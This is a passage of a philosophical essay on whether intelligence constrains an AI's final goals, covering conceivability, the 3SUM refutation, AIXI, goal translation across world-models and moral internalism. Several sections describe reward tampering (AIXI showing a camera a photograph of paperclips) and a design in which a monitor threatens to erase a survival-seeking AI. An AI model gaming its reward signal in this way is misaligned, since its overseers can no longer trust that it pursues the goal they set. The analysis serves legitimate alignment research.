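The strong link would also have odd consequences that materialism doesn't have. Some versions of Block's enormous lookup table would be possible and others impossible, even though they differ only in their entries and neither logic nor the nature of tables explains why. A materialist who denies that zombies are possible can at least attribute the gap to consciousness, which is puzzling in a way that a table's contents are not.

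### Contradictions that nobody has found

The defender's other option is to say that the paperclip maker is conceivable only at first sight. A standard illustration of the difference between conceivability at first sight and on perfect reflection is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 11 and 17. In December 2026 it was still a conjecture, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis 2026) treats it as one. Both its truth and its falsity are therefore conceivable at first sight. But mathematical truths don't vary between possible worlds, so one of the two is impossible, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that the impossible one would still be conceivable on perfect reflection.

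Someone can picture a computer printing a huge even number and a message that no two primes add up to it. This would be just as easy to picture if Goldbach's conjecture were true, because the picture leaves out the arithmetic. People who imagine an intelligent paperclip maker may likewise be leaving out the details that determine whether one is possible.

Mallozzi reports that Graham Priest objects to the idea of perfect reflection. He says any decent mathematician can conceive of Goldbach's conjecture being true and of its being false, and could still do both if a proof appeared. Priest also complains that an infallible reasoner with no limits is not much use to mortals. Chalmers answers that the mathematicians only fail to rule out the false alternative, and can't coherently fill in the details of a situation where it is true.

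This protects the principle but makes it hard to use. The principle implies that if the paperclip maker is ideally conceivable, some possible world contains one, but we have no ideal reasoner to consult about whether it is ideally conceivable.

In a 1998 article, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen drew a sceptical conclusion from difficulties of this kind. He accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood somewhere else in the room. But he doubts that we can judge possibilities remote from ordinary life, and compares this to judging distances by eye, which works well enough across a room but not across space. To know that iron could be transparent, to take one of his examples, we would need some idea of how its atoms could let light through, and we don't get that by picturing a clear block and calling it iron.

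A superintelligence with one trivial goal seems remote in this sense. If van Inwagen is right, we can't learn that it is possible merely by picturing it. But he claims only that we can't tell whether remote possibilities are genuine, so his scepticism doesn't help someone who claims to know that a link exists. Nor does it greatly weaken the case for worrying about AI, because people who have no good grounds for ruling out a dangerous machine have reason to take precautions even if they don't know that one is possible.

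One could also reply that we leave out details in everyday cases too, as when we agree that a table could have been by the window without working out the physics. On a more modest principle than Chalmers's, conceiving of something gives us some evidence that it is possible, which further information can override. Mizrahi and Morrow consider this retreat and think it leaves arguments from conceivability weaker than their users assume. The modest principle still seems more sensible. We trust our judgement about the table because we have seen many tables moved, and we have much less experience of minds far more capable than ours.

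However, a remote possibility can become familiar, as happened with programs that play chess and Go better than any human and aim only at winning. We can learn about wider abilities from the systems that people build. Mallozzi doubts that knowledge drawn from experience extends beyond what the laws of nature allow, but forecasts about AI don't need to go beyond that.

### The 3SUM problem

Computer scientists recently learned how unreliable expert opinion can be about questions that reasoning alone can settle. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, −2, 3, 4, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. Trying every triple in a list of $n$ numbers takes about $n^3$ steps, but the textbook method takes only about $n^2$. It sorts the list and then, for each number $x$, looks for two others that add up to $-x$, starting with the smallest and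 the largest. If their sum is too low, it replaces the smaller number with the next one up, and if the sum is too high, it replaces the larger number with the next one down.

For decades, nobody could beat this method by a fixed power of $n$, for example with a method that took $n^{1.9}$ steps. The 3SUM hypothesis was that nobody ever would. Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams called it central to their field and referred to a "long-standing barrier". The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing it two years before he published them, unchanged, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he noted was not mathematical evidence, and that he himself thought there wasn't one.

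There were also proofs, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, an algorithm needs about $n^2$ steps if it can learn about the numbers only by testing whether weighted sums of three of them are positive, negative or zero.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm. It reduces the number of steps by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, which is a saving of less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. This refutes the hypothesis because the hypothesis ruled out any saving of this form, however small.

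The misjudgement is more striking because the algorithm builds on methods that were already known. Researchers had shown how to convert a 3SUM problem into a problem about triangles in networks, in order to show that the triangle problem was hard. The same conversion turns a fast method for triangles into a fast method for 3SUM. Finding the triangles requires multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off certain entries of the result. The new algorithm uses a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but omits steps that are needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed.

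So the result needed no new observations. The hypothesis had always been false, and a perfect reasoner could have worked this out in 1982. Experts found it conceivable because they had not combined the right ideas, some of which had been in print for decades.

The same algorithm gave a faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which refuted a similar hypothesis. Later that month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a third hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logical puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. But a clever algorithm does not always turn up. The fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, says that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, and it turned out to be true. Gasarch, who had favoured all four assumptions, scored himself one out of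 four.

### An efficient planner with any goal

We can state a link between intelligence and goals in the same form, as the claim that no planner with realistic time and memory has paperclips as its only final goal. With exact definitions of "planner", "realistic" and "goal", this would be a mathematical claim. If it were true, a superintelligent paperclip maker with realistic resources would be conceivable only at first sight. The link would also exclude look-alikes with the same resources, because it would concern what a system can do, not what we call it. But it would be a priori, like the answer to the 3SUM question, so it would not be an a posteriori necessity like "water is H2O".

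A defender might argue for it on the grounds that nobody has designed an efficient general planner with this goal. The same reasoning failed for 3SUM, and it is weaker here because far fewer people have tried. A proof about planners of one design, such as those that learn from rewards, would be like the proofs about restricted algorithms, because it might not apply to planners of other designs. But it would be equally hasty to conclude that an efficient general planner with this goal must exist because nobody can see what would prevent it. Before the Unique Games Conjecture was proved, nobody had a proof ruling out fast approximate methods for those problems either.

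A formal proof of the link would leave open whether its definitions capture what people mean by intelligence and goals. Karazoupis tested how easily a formal statement can miss its intended meaning by writing a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the given number with a weaker condition, which the primes 3 and 3 met for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof as valid, although it didn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

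### Moral truths that move whoever knows them

The best-known philosophical argument for a link comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It runs:

1. There are moral truths of this kind.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would move the agent to act on them, even against its earlier goals.

It follows, as Häggström concedes, that no sufficiently intelligent agent would go on pursuing only paperclips, assuming that morality asks for something else.

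To support the second claim, a realist can point out that a superintelligence would have to be very good at mathematics, and that we can't see or touch mathematical truths any more than moral ones. It would be strange if a mind that reasoned well about everything else never worked out that paperclips aren't worth devoting a universe to. We can imagine such a mind, but we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who reasons well about everything except evolution, and we wouldn't expect a much more intelligent version of that scientist to keep getting evolution wrong.

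This reply is effective against the appeal to imagination but doesn't establish the second claim. Reasoning can show an agent that its beliefs or aims conflict, but wanting only paperclips need not involve any conflict. Agents that start with different values might all reason flawlessly and still settle on different values, whereas in mathematics they could at least check one another's proofs. The third claim is also disputed, since many philosophers think that someone can know what is right and not care.

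If the realist's link holds, we could usually discover it a priori. Realists who think reasoning can reveal basic moral truths, such as that agony is bad, don't think we need experiments to learn them. Those who think moral knowledge necessarily motivates usually defend this by reflecting on what it is to judge that one ought to do something. If all of this is right, perfect reflection would reveal that a superintelligence couldn't want only paperclips, so the link would be like Goldbach's conjecture rather than like the fact that water is H2O.

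The link would exclude look-alikes only if the ability to plan and discover things brought moral knowledge and motivation with it. Some realists say instead that an agent unmoved by moral truths isn't fully *rational*, but such an agent could still be better than any human at science and persuasion.

Some moral realists think "good" refers to whatever natural property has guided our use of the word, and that we discover which property this is through experience, as we discovered the nature of water. "Goodness is such-and-such" could then be an a posteriori necessity. But these realists usually deny that knowing what is good necessarily motivates anyone, so an AI could discover the nature of goodness and carry on making paperclips.

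A realist could also hold that moral truths are strong necessities, which no amount of reasoning from the other facts would reveal. Chalmers considers moral truths that have no a priori connection to the underlying facts, and rejects the views that imply them. Even if such truths existed, they would make the second claim harder to defend, because greater intelligence alone would not be enough to discover them.

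## Constructing a counterexample instead of imagining one

Even if we can imagine a superintelligent paperclip maker, a hidden link between intelligence and final goals could still make one impossible. A construction would make such a link much harder to defend. Similarly, imagining a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is no evidence against it, but finding one would refute it. If somebody builds an agent with a goal that a proposed link excludes, or proves that such an agent is possible, the link is false.

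How much a construction refutes depends on which laws of nature the agent could exist under. An agent that runs on a real computer refutes the link whether it is claimed to be naturally or metaphysically necessary. An agent that could exist only under other laws of nature refutes only the claim of metaphysical necessity. If the link is claimed only for some agents, such as those that learn from experience, an agent that doesn't learn can't refute it.

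### One planner, two goals

A small construction shows how the argument works. A robot starts in the bottom-left square of this grid and has to reach the top-right square in four moves, each one square up or to the right. It picks up any paperclips and waters any plants it passes.

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 plant | 1 paperclip | Finish |
| Middle | 2 plants | 2 paperclips, 1 plant | 3 plants |
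| Bottom | Start | 1 paperclip | 4 paperclips |

The robot's planning routine lists the possible routes, works out what the robot would find on each one, scores the results with a utility function $U$ and picks the route with the highest score:

$$\text{chosen route} = \arg\max_{p}\; U(\text{outcome of } p)$$

Here $p$ is one of six routes, and "arg max" means the $p$ that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The table gives each route's score under two utility functions, one that counts paperclips and one that counts watered plants.

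| Route | Paperclips | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, up | **5** | 3 |
| right, up, right, up | 3 | 4 |
| right, up, up, right | 4 | 1 |
| up, right, right, up | 2 | **6** |
| up, right, up, right | 3 | 3 |
| up, up, right, right | 1 | 3 |

With the first function, the robot goes along the bottom row and collects five paperclips. With the second, it goes along the middle row and waters six plants. If $U$ were minus the number of paperclips, the robot would go up the left-hand side to avoid all but one of them. The listing, predicting and comparing are the same each time and take the same number of steps.

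This program refutes the claim that planning as such requires some particular goal. But a link might hold only above a certain level of ability, and a program that compares six routes is not highly intelligent. To refute such a link, we need a highly intelligent planner.

### AIXI and its replaceable term

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis in three stages. He argues first that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, second that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and third that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other AIs. The first stage starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, says there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

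AIXI acts in steps, exchanging actions for observations and rewards as in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. At step $k$ it chooses the policy

$$p_k = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \left[\, r_k^{pq} + r_{k+1}^{pq} + \dots + r_m^{pq} \,\right]$$

- $p$ is a policy, a rule that says what to do after each possible series of observations and rewards.
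- $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum covers every program that fits the agent's history.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. As in the Legg–Hutter measure, shorter programs get more weight, so AIXI gives more credence to simpler explanations.
- $r_k^{pq}$ is the reward at step $k$ if the agent follows $p$ and its environment is $q$. The bracket adds up all the rewards from now until the last step, $m$.

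AIXI then takes the first action that $p_k$ prescribes, sees what comes back and repeats the calculation.

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so that the shorter has four times the weight of the longer. If the shorter is right, the left lever brings a reward of 1 and the right lever brings nothing. If the longer is right, the left lever brings nothing and the right lever brings 5. Weighted this way, the left lever scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right lever scores 1 × 5 = 5. AIXI therefore pulls the right lever, although it assigns a probability of 4/5 to getting nothing from it.

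The goal enters the formula only through the bracket. The rest of the rule weighs hypotheses and compares policies, using only a number from the bracket. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the agent's history and proved that a best policy still exists. "Continuous" means roughly that events make less and less difference to the utility the further in the future they occur.

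Some condition like this is necessary. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it presses. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best, and an agent that waited forever would get nothing. This is only a mild exception to complete freedom of goals, because an agent that pressed at step 1,000 would still get 0.999.

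Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is "best" only in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Other agents may do better in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward at every later step or to none ever again, and the agent has no way to tell which action does which. No agent can do well in both versions of this environment. AIXI may also never come to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). These are limits on what any agent can learn, and they already arise when the goal is ordinary reward, so they don't suggest that an intelligent agent would be unable to pursue paperclips in particular.

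### What AIXI fails to refute

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can carry out the calculation in its formula. Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*. It is at least as good, in a certain sense, as any agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ steps to choose each action. Its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is only 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, $2^l$ is about $10^{90}$.

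Like Block's giant lookup table, AIXI*tl* therefore counts against a metaphysically necessary link if it is possible in a world with enough space and time, but it is no evidence against a link that holds under our laws of nature.

AIXI is also not part of the world it models. Genewein and colleagues point out that it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so it can't represent itself as part of its environment. They also report a recent extension of the theory that addresses this. If having a body to maintain is what makes intelligent agents care about survival, AIXI is the wrong agent to use as a counterexample.

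A more basic objection is that AIXI pursues rewards, not paperclips. Suppose an engineer connects the reward to a camera that counts paperclips. AIXI will try to make the count as high as possible, and holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera may be easier than making any. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström discuss machines that tamper with their own measure of success, and conclude that we were wrong about such a machine's final goal, which was a high number all along. By that reasoning, every version of AIXI with a reward signal has the same final goal, and changing what causes the reward changes only the means.

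This objection holds against Armstrong's published argument, in which he claims that AIXI works for any "reward signal". In an earlier draft, he wrote that it works for any "utility function" and called the thesis "trivially true" in this extreme case. Wyeth and Hutter's result supports something closer to the draft, but their utility functions still score histories of actions and observations. One of them could reward AIXI for outputting the digits of pi, with later digits counting for less. Bostrom mentions a goal very like this, and it involves no camera that AIXI could fool. But an agent with this goal would just print digits, as a short ordinary program can, and would hardly use its intelligence.

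To want paperclips themselves, an agent needs a way to recognise paperclips in its model of the world. AIXI's models are arbitrary programs, and nothing in them is labelled "paperclip".

### Goals in a changing picture of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better model. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms, and it no longer knows what it wants. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to what it perceives, but he finds that unsatisfactory, since people who build an agent care about its effects on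 the world.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the agent's new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's method matches positions in the old and new models so that their predictions about where the agent's moves will take it and what it will see agree as closely as possible. A computer search matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

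De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), finds the known solutions unsatisfying and doubts that a good one exists. Taylor expects goals to vary with intelligence because more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate models, and goals are most naturally stated in terms of a model. On this view, paperclips are most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence, and caring about them becomes less natural as an agent's understanding grows.

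Taylor also argues that agents with limited computing power don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay fixed. One reason is that a simple agent lacks the computing power for perfectly consistent preferences, while a very intelligent agent has an incentive to acquire them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. Taylor concludes that intelligence changes values without making all agents converge on the same ones.

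If Taylor is right, intelligence and final goals are linked, but only loosely. The pressure towards consistency works against circular preferences, and a preference for more paperclips is not circular. The argument about models threatens the paperclip maker more, but it doesn't show that the goal must disappear. People wanted gold long before anyone knew about atoms. When they learned that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they knew more exactly what they had wanted, because "gold" already applied to whatever shared the nature of the samples. An agent could define its goal by samples in the same way. This works less well if the samples turn out to have two natures, as with jade, or if there are no samples. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then finds out that heaven doesn't exist.

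Even in that case the agent might keep its goal. Armstrong points out that an intelligence could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of logic. It would soon see that this meant proving logic inconsistent, and it could work on that. An agent can also settle an unclear goal in several ways, for example by deciding whether plastic clips count. Each choice changes the goal slightly, but none turns it into concern for survival or for people. In a comment on Taylor's post, Wei Dai says that unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values, it still matters which values they have.

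### The ideal designer

Armstrong recognises that AIXI could never run in our world, so he turns to a thought experiment. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with all its impossible resources and some goal G, has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. It would design the most effective one possible, and Armstrong says this AI is the intelligent real-world agent with goal G that we were looking for. The designer itself needn't be possible, because it serves only to show that the design exists.

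The weak point is the move from "the most effective one possible" to "intelligent". Even an engineer of unlimited skill could only build a bad boat out of salt. Similarly, if a natural law prevented efficient agents from having goal G, the designer's best agent with that goal would be weak. Armstrong states the step conditionally, saying that the AI can exist if the designer can succeed, but a defender of the link disputes that the designer can succeed.

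He then tries to show how much the defender has to believe. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal G:

1. No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
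4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could do these things either.
6. No pattern of reward-based training could produce such an agent.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he adds that the others all follow from the first and only illustrate its strength. So the defender is making one bold claim rather than seven independent ones. Laws of nature also normally have strong consequences. A rich society that spent a million years trying to build a perpetual motion machine would fail, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the laws of thermodynamics. But physicists have excellent evidence for those laws, and nobody has comparable evidence for a law that connects intelligence with goals. Armstrong's list is a fair reason to ask for such evidence, but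 it doesn't prove that none could exist.

The fourth claim is the hardest to accept, since societies have organised themselves to build pyramids and land people on the Moon. But the link implies failure only for a society whose final goal was paperclips, not for one that made them because aliens paid for them.

Armstrong has a better argument, about superintelligent AI that people could build. Suppose they built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about each available action and choose the one that served G best. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the link has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would stop answering accurately when someone used its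 answers for the wrong purpose.

The argument improves on the appeal to an ideal designer because it describes how to build the agent. But it relies on two parts that don't yet exist in the required form. A defender of the link might say that the Oracle needs goals of its own to decide what to investigate, and that those goals would influence its answers. The human-level part also has to think of the right questions, and a plan might be too complicated for it to ask about. Engineers could test these claims about how such systems work.

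Armstrong also suggests joining a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival to a simple monitor that punishes or erases it if it stops serving G. Such an AI would work as hard for G as a person with a gun to their head. This design is a weaker counterexample to a link that makes every intelligence care about survival, because the intelligent part still cares about it. But it shows that such a link would offer little protection, since the whole system would still make paperclips.

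### Goals and the company an agent keeps

An agent that could exist on its own might not survive among others. Miller and colleagues divide environments into three classes. If an AI is by far the most powerful agent around, they think the orthogonality thesis applies in full. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, it will probably change its goals somewhat to win their trust or resist their threats, and the changes will depend on its intelligence. In the third class, many equally advanced AIs compete for scarce resources, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they fail to agree on limits to the competition.

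In that last class they expect almost complete convergence. They imagine that every day each AI is paired with another for a game in which it gains by being a trustworthy partner, and that it can prove its trustworthiness only by valuing trustworthiness for its own sake. The more weight its goals give to trustworthiness, the more resources it gets. If many of the AIs are close to running out of resources, each has to raise that weight a little above its rivals', until its goals give almost no weight to paperclips.

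This challenges strong orthogonality, which covers every environment, but not weak orthogonality, which needs only one suitable environment for each pairing. Armstrong also avoids the challenge, because he claims only that agents with each pairing can exist, not that they would stay that way. Miller and colleagues doubt that even fierce competition would reduce the weight on paperclips to zero, since the original AI would probably have allowed only changes it expected to lead to more paperclips.

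*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes a similar argument about which minds will arise and persist. It claims that selection favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding more of the world. If so, we should expect few paperclip makers, even though they are possible.

### Links that survive

AIXI is extremely intelligent but can't run, and the grid program runs but isn't intelligent. Neither rules out a link that applies only to capable agents that could exist in our world, or one that applies only to agents that acquire their abilities by learning.

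Efficient planners depend on their goals to some extent. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the robot would have about 35 billion possible routes. It could avoid listing them by starting at the finish and working backwards, recording for each square the highest score obtainable from there. This takes only 400 entries, and it works equally well for paperclips and for plants, because a route's score is the sum of what the robot finds in each square. But suppose the goal were to maximize a score computed from the whole route by a scrambling function like those that protect passwords. The goal would be short to write down, yet as far as anyone knows the robot would have to check nearly every route to find the best one. An agent could have this goal but could not pursue it well on a large grid.

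Arbital's strong form of the thesis already allows for this, because the difficulty lies in working out how to achieve the goal. Making paperclips involves no such scrambling. To rule out paperclips as a final goal, a defender of the link would have to find something about them that defeats every efficient method of planning, or show that any agent using the efficient methods would also have another goal.

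Learning creates a different kind of dependence between ability and goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes an agent that can switch goals while it is running from a *design* that can produce agents with any goal. A planner with a separate model of the world can switch goals, like the robot on the grid, but planning everything afresh takes a lot of computation. Many trained systems instead learn directly which actions earn reward, and they may learn only the facts about the world that matter for that reward. If an engineer later changes the reward, the old habits may be useless.

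However, as readers of the post replied, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and another system could have learned the other goal from the start. Entanglement within each system would rule out a paperclip goal only if no training process could produce both high ability and that goal. This is Armstrong's sixth claim. Experiments that train models to have chosen goals can test it for current methods and levels of ability.

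A link that survived those tests might still mean only that agents with some goals take more computing power to build. If a capable paperclip maker needed ten times as much computing power as a capable agent with some other goal, a developer with just enough for the other agent couldn't build the paperclip maker, but one with ten times as much could.

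## Moral judgement and motivation as a link studied by experiment

Philosophers have tried to test one supposedly necessary link between a mental capacity and motivation. Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates. On this view, if you judge that you ought to keep a promise, you are at least a little motivated to keep it, although laziness or fear may stop you. Externalists think the motivation comes from something separate, such as a wish to be a good person, and that someone could make the same judgement without caring at all. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Like the superintelligent paperclip maker, the amoralist seems easy to imagine and would refute a supposedly necessary link just by being possible.

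The moral realist's argument for a link between intelligence and goals requires an especially strong form of internalism, on which moral knowledge overrides an agent's earlier goals. Internalism is also a useful precedent, because some of its defenders have stopped treating it as a priori and looked for empirical evidence.

### From imagined amoralists to real people

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes how internalists weakened their claim. A depressed woman might judge that she ought to visit a friend yet feel no inclination to go. Many internalists therefore say only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Others say that an amoralist makes sense only against a background of motivation, for example if she used to care or most people in her community do. These changes deal with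 particular imagined cases, but internalists and their opponents still report different intuitions about what is possible.

Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, put such cases to 176 people, almost all of them students. In the simplest case, Anna watches a television programme about a famine and has no motivation at all to give money. They asked whether she could still think that she is morally required to give some. Other versions add that Anna is mentally healthy, apathetic, depressed or a psychopath. The last version is about a whole society where nobody is ever motivated to give.

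| Case | Participants who answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| No further details | 76% |
| Mentally healthy | 79% |
| Apathetic | 60% |
| Depressed | 79% |
| Psychopath | 42% |
| Whole society | 72% |

Participants answered yes and no in the same proportions about the healthy Anna and the depressed one. Internalists who limit their claim to healthy people should have expected most participants to say no about the healthy Anna and yes about the depressed one. Only the answers about the psychopath fitted what internalists say about amoralists, and the majority there was small.

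The survey is about what people are willing to call a moral judgement, and they could be wrong about what moral judgements are, as people were wrong when they called whales fish. Some internalists therefore treat their view as a hypothesis about moral judgements themselves and test it against evidence about real people. Björklund and colleagues point out that this kind of internalism allows that amoralists are conceivable. We can combine it with Kripke's account of water. If motivation turned out to be part of the essential nature of moral judgement, an amoralist would be conceivable but impossible, like water without H2O.

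### Patients who seem to know what is right

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that some real people make moral judgements without being motivated by them. These people have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Neurologists call the resulting condition "acquired sociopathy".

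According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), these patients perform normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral claims agree with other people's. Yet they often fail to act as they say people should. Emotionally charged stimuli, such as disturbing pictures, make most people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The patients lack this response, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack motivation.

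Roskies uses the patients to present internalists with a dilemma. An internalist might say that moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about moral judgement from it. If the internalist makes a more substantial claim, she thinks the patients are counterexamples to it.

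The skin measurements are indirect evidence for this. They show that the patients are not aroused by things that arouse other people, but someone can be motivated to act without a measurable skin response. There is also evidence that the patients' moral judgement is not entirely normal. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) compared nine patients with this damage to seven with other brain damage and eight healthy people. The damage affected how patients judged intentions, and many moral judgements depend on whether somebody meant to do harm. The groups were small, as they usually are in studies of rare injuries.

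The age at injury also matters, since people injured early in life can become violent, while those injured later do not. Those injured later may refrain from violence because their moral judgements still motivate them, or out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a later remark by Roskies that the evidence is inconclusive because researchers have not yet done "the best-designed tests".

### Whether the patients believe what they say

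Michael Cholbi agrees with Roskies that the patients reason well about morality, understand moral concepts and lack the usual motivation. But he doubts that they hold the moral beliefs they express. Someone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that such reasoning can't explain how the patients answer a direct question, such as whether it is wrong to sell people. To answer yes, they need a premise that isn't hypothetical, such as that slavery is wrong. If Cholbi said that they merely suppose this, he would have to explain how brain damage turned a belief into a supposition with the same content, since healthy people believe it and the patients presumably did before they were injured.

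Cholbi also argues that the patients have trouble understanding other people's minds, and that people use the same brain mechanism to understand their own. If so, the patients' reports of their own beliefs may be unreliable. Roskies answers that the patients did badly at recognising a faux pas, which requires a sense of how a remark will make somebody feel, but did normally on the standard test of understanding false beliefs. That test requires seeing that a person who missed an event will act on out-of-date information. The patients' difficulty therefore seems to be with emotions rather than beliefs.

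Cholbi's remaining argument is that people characteristically act on what they believe, and these patients don't. If "characteristically" means "always", he is assuming the internalism that the patients' cases are supposed to test. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. Roskies's replies seem right, but they show only that the patients have moral beliefs, not that those beliefs leave them completely unmoved.

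Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine offer internalists several other explanations of the patients. The patients might lack moral concepts, might use moral words only to report what other people think, or might be motivated after all. Any one of these explanations would be enough to reconcile a given patient with internalism. But if we refuse to credit people with a moral judgement whenever they are unmotivated, no patient could ever refute internalism.

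### Psychopaths and the evidence from emotion

Psychopaths raise the same difficulty, because they seem to know what other people consider wrong and not to care. Kennett and Fine argue that psychopaths' moral statements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. Some studies also suggest that psychopaths are worse than other people at distinguishing moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as wearing black to a funeral. This would help internalists, because people without moral concepts can't be amoralists.

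In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar objects that both sides assume their own theory when they decide whether psychopaths make moral judgements. He suggests treating moral judgement as a natural kind instead, so that science can supply a criterion for it without favouring either side. By a leading criterion, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not entirely absent. Kumar concludes that psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism, but he still thinks they are a problem for it because it can't explain their moral deficits.

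Kumar's approach is fairer than deciding each case by one's own theory, but it makes a strict necessity harder to state, because it is unclear how much motivation an internalist should expect from someone who only partly makes a moral judgement. The dispute about psychopaths also continues. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, proposes another theory of their moral judgement and rejects the idea that they simply fail to act on it.

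The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence as a whole favours internalism, which he treats as a psychological thesis. His argument is simple:

1. Moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes.
2. Emotional attitudes motivate.
3. So moral judgements motivate.

The first premise is the controversial one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes Prinz's evidence for it. Brain imaging suggests that people enter emotional states when they make moral judgements. Experimenters can also change people's moral judgements by changing their emotions. People who feel disgusted judge wrongdoing more harshly. Making people happy strengthens their positive moral judgements but not their negative ones, and making them angry does the reverse. Prinz also points to people with emotional deficits. Psychopaths have deficits in several negative emotions, though not in disgust, and are insensitive to crimes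 against persons. People with Huntington's disease have deficits in disgust and sometimes behave in sexually deviant ways.

Much of this evidence shows only that emotions accompany moral judgements or affect them. A driver's anger may affect how fast she goes without being part of what driving is. The evidence about missing emotions is more relevant, because if moral judgement consists of emotions, it should weaken when they do. But the Huntington's cases concern behaviour more than judgement. Someone could lack disgust, still judge that an act is wrong and do it anyway, as an externalist would expect.

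Björklund and colleagues recommend combining many kinds of data instead of relying on a few studies of unusual patients. This would help establish what moral judgements are usually like, though it might not show that they must be like that.

### Why the evidence left necessity open

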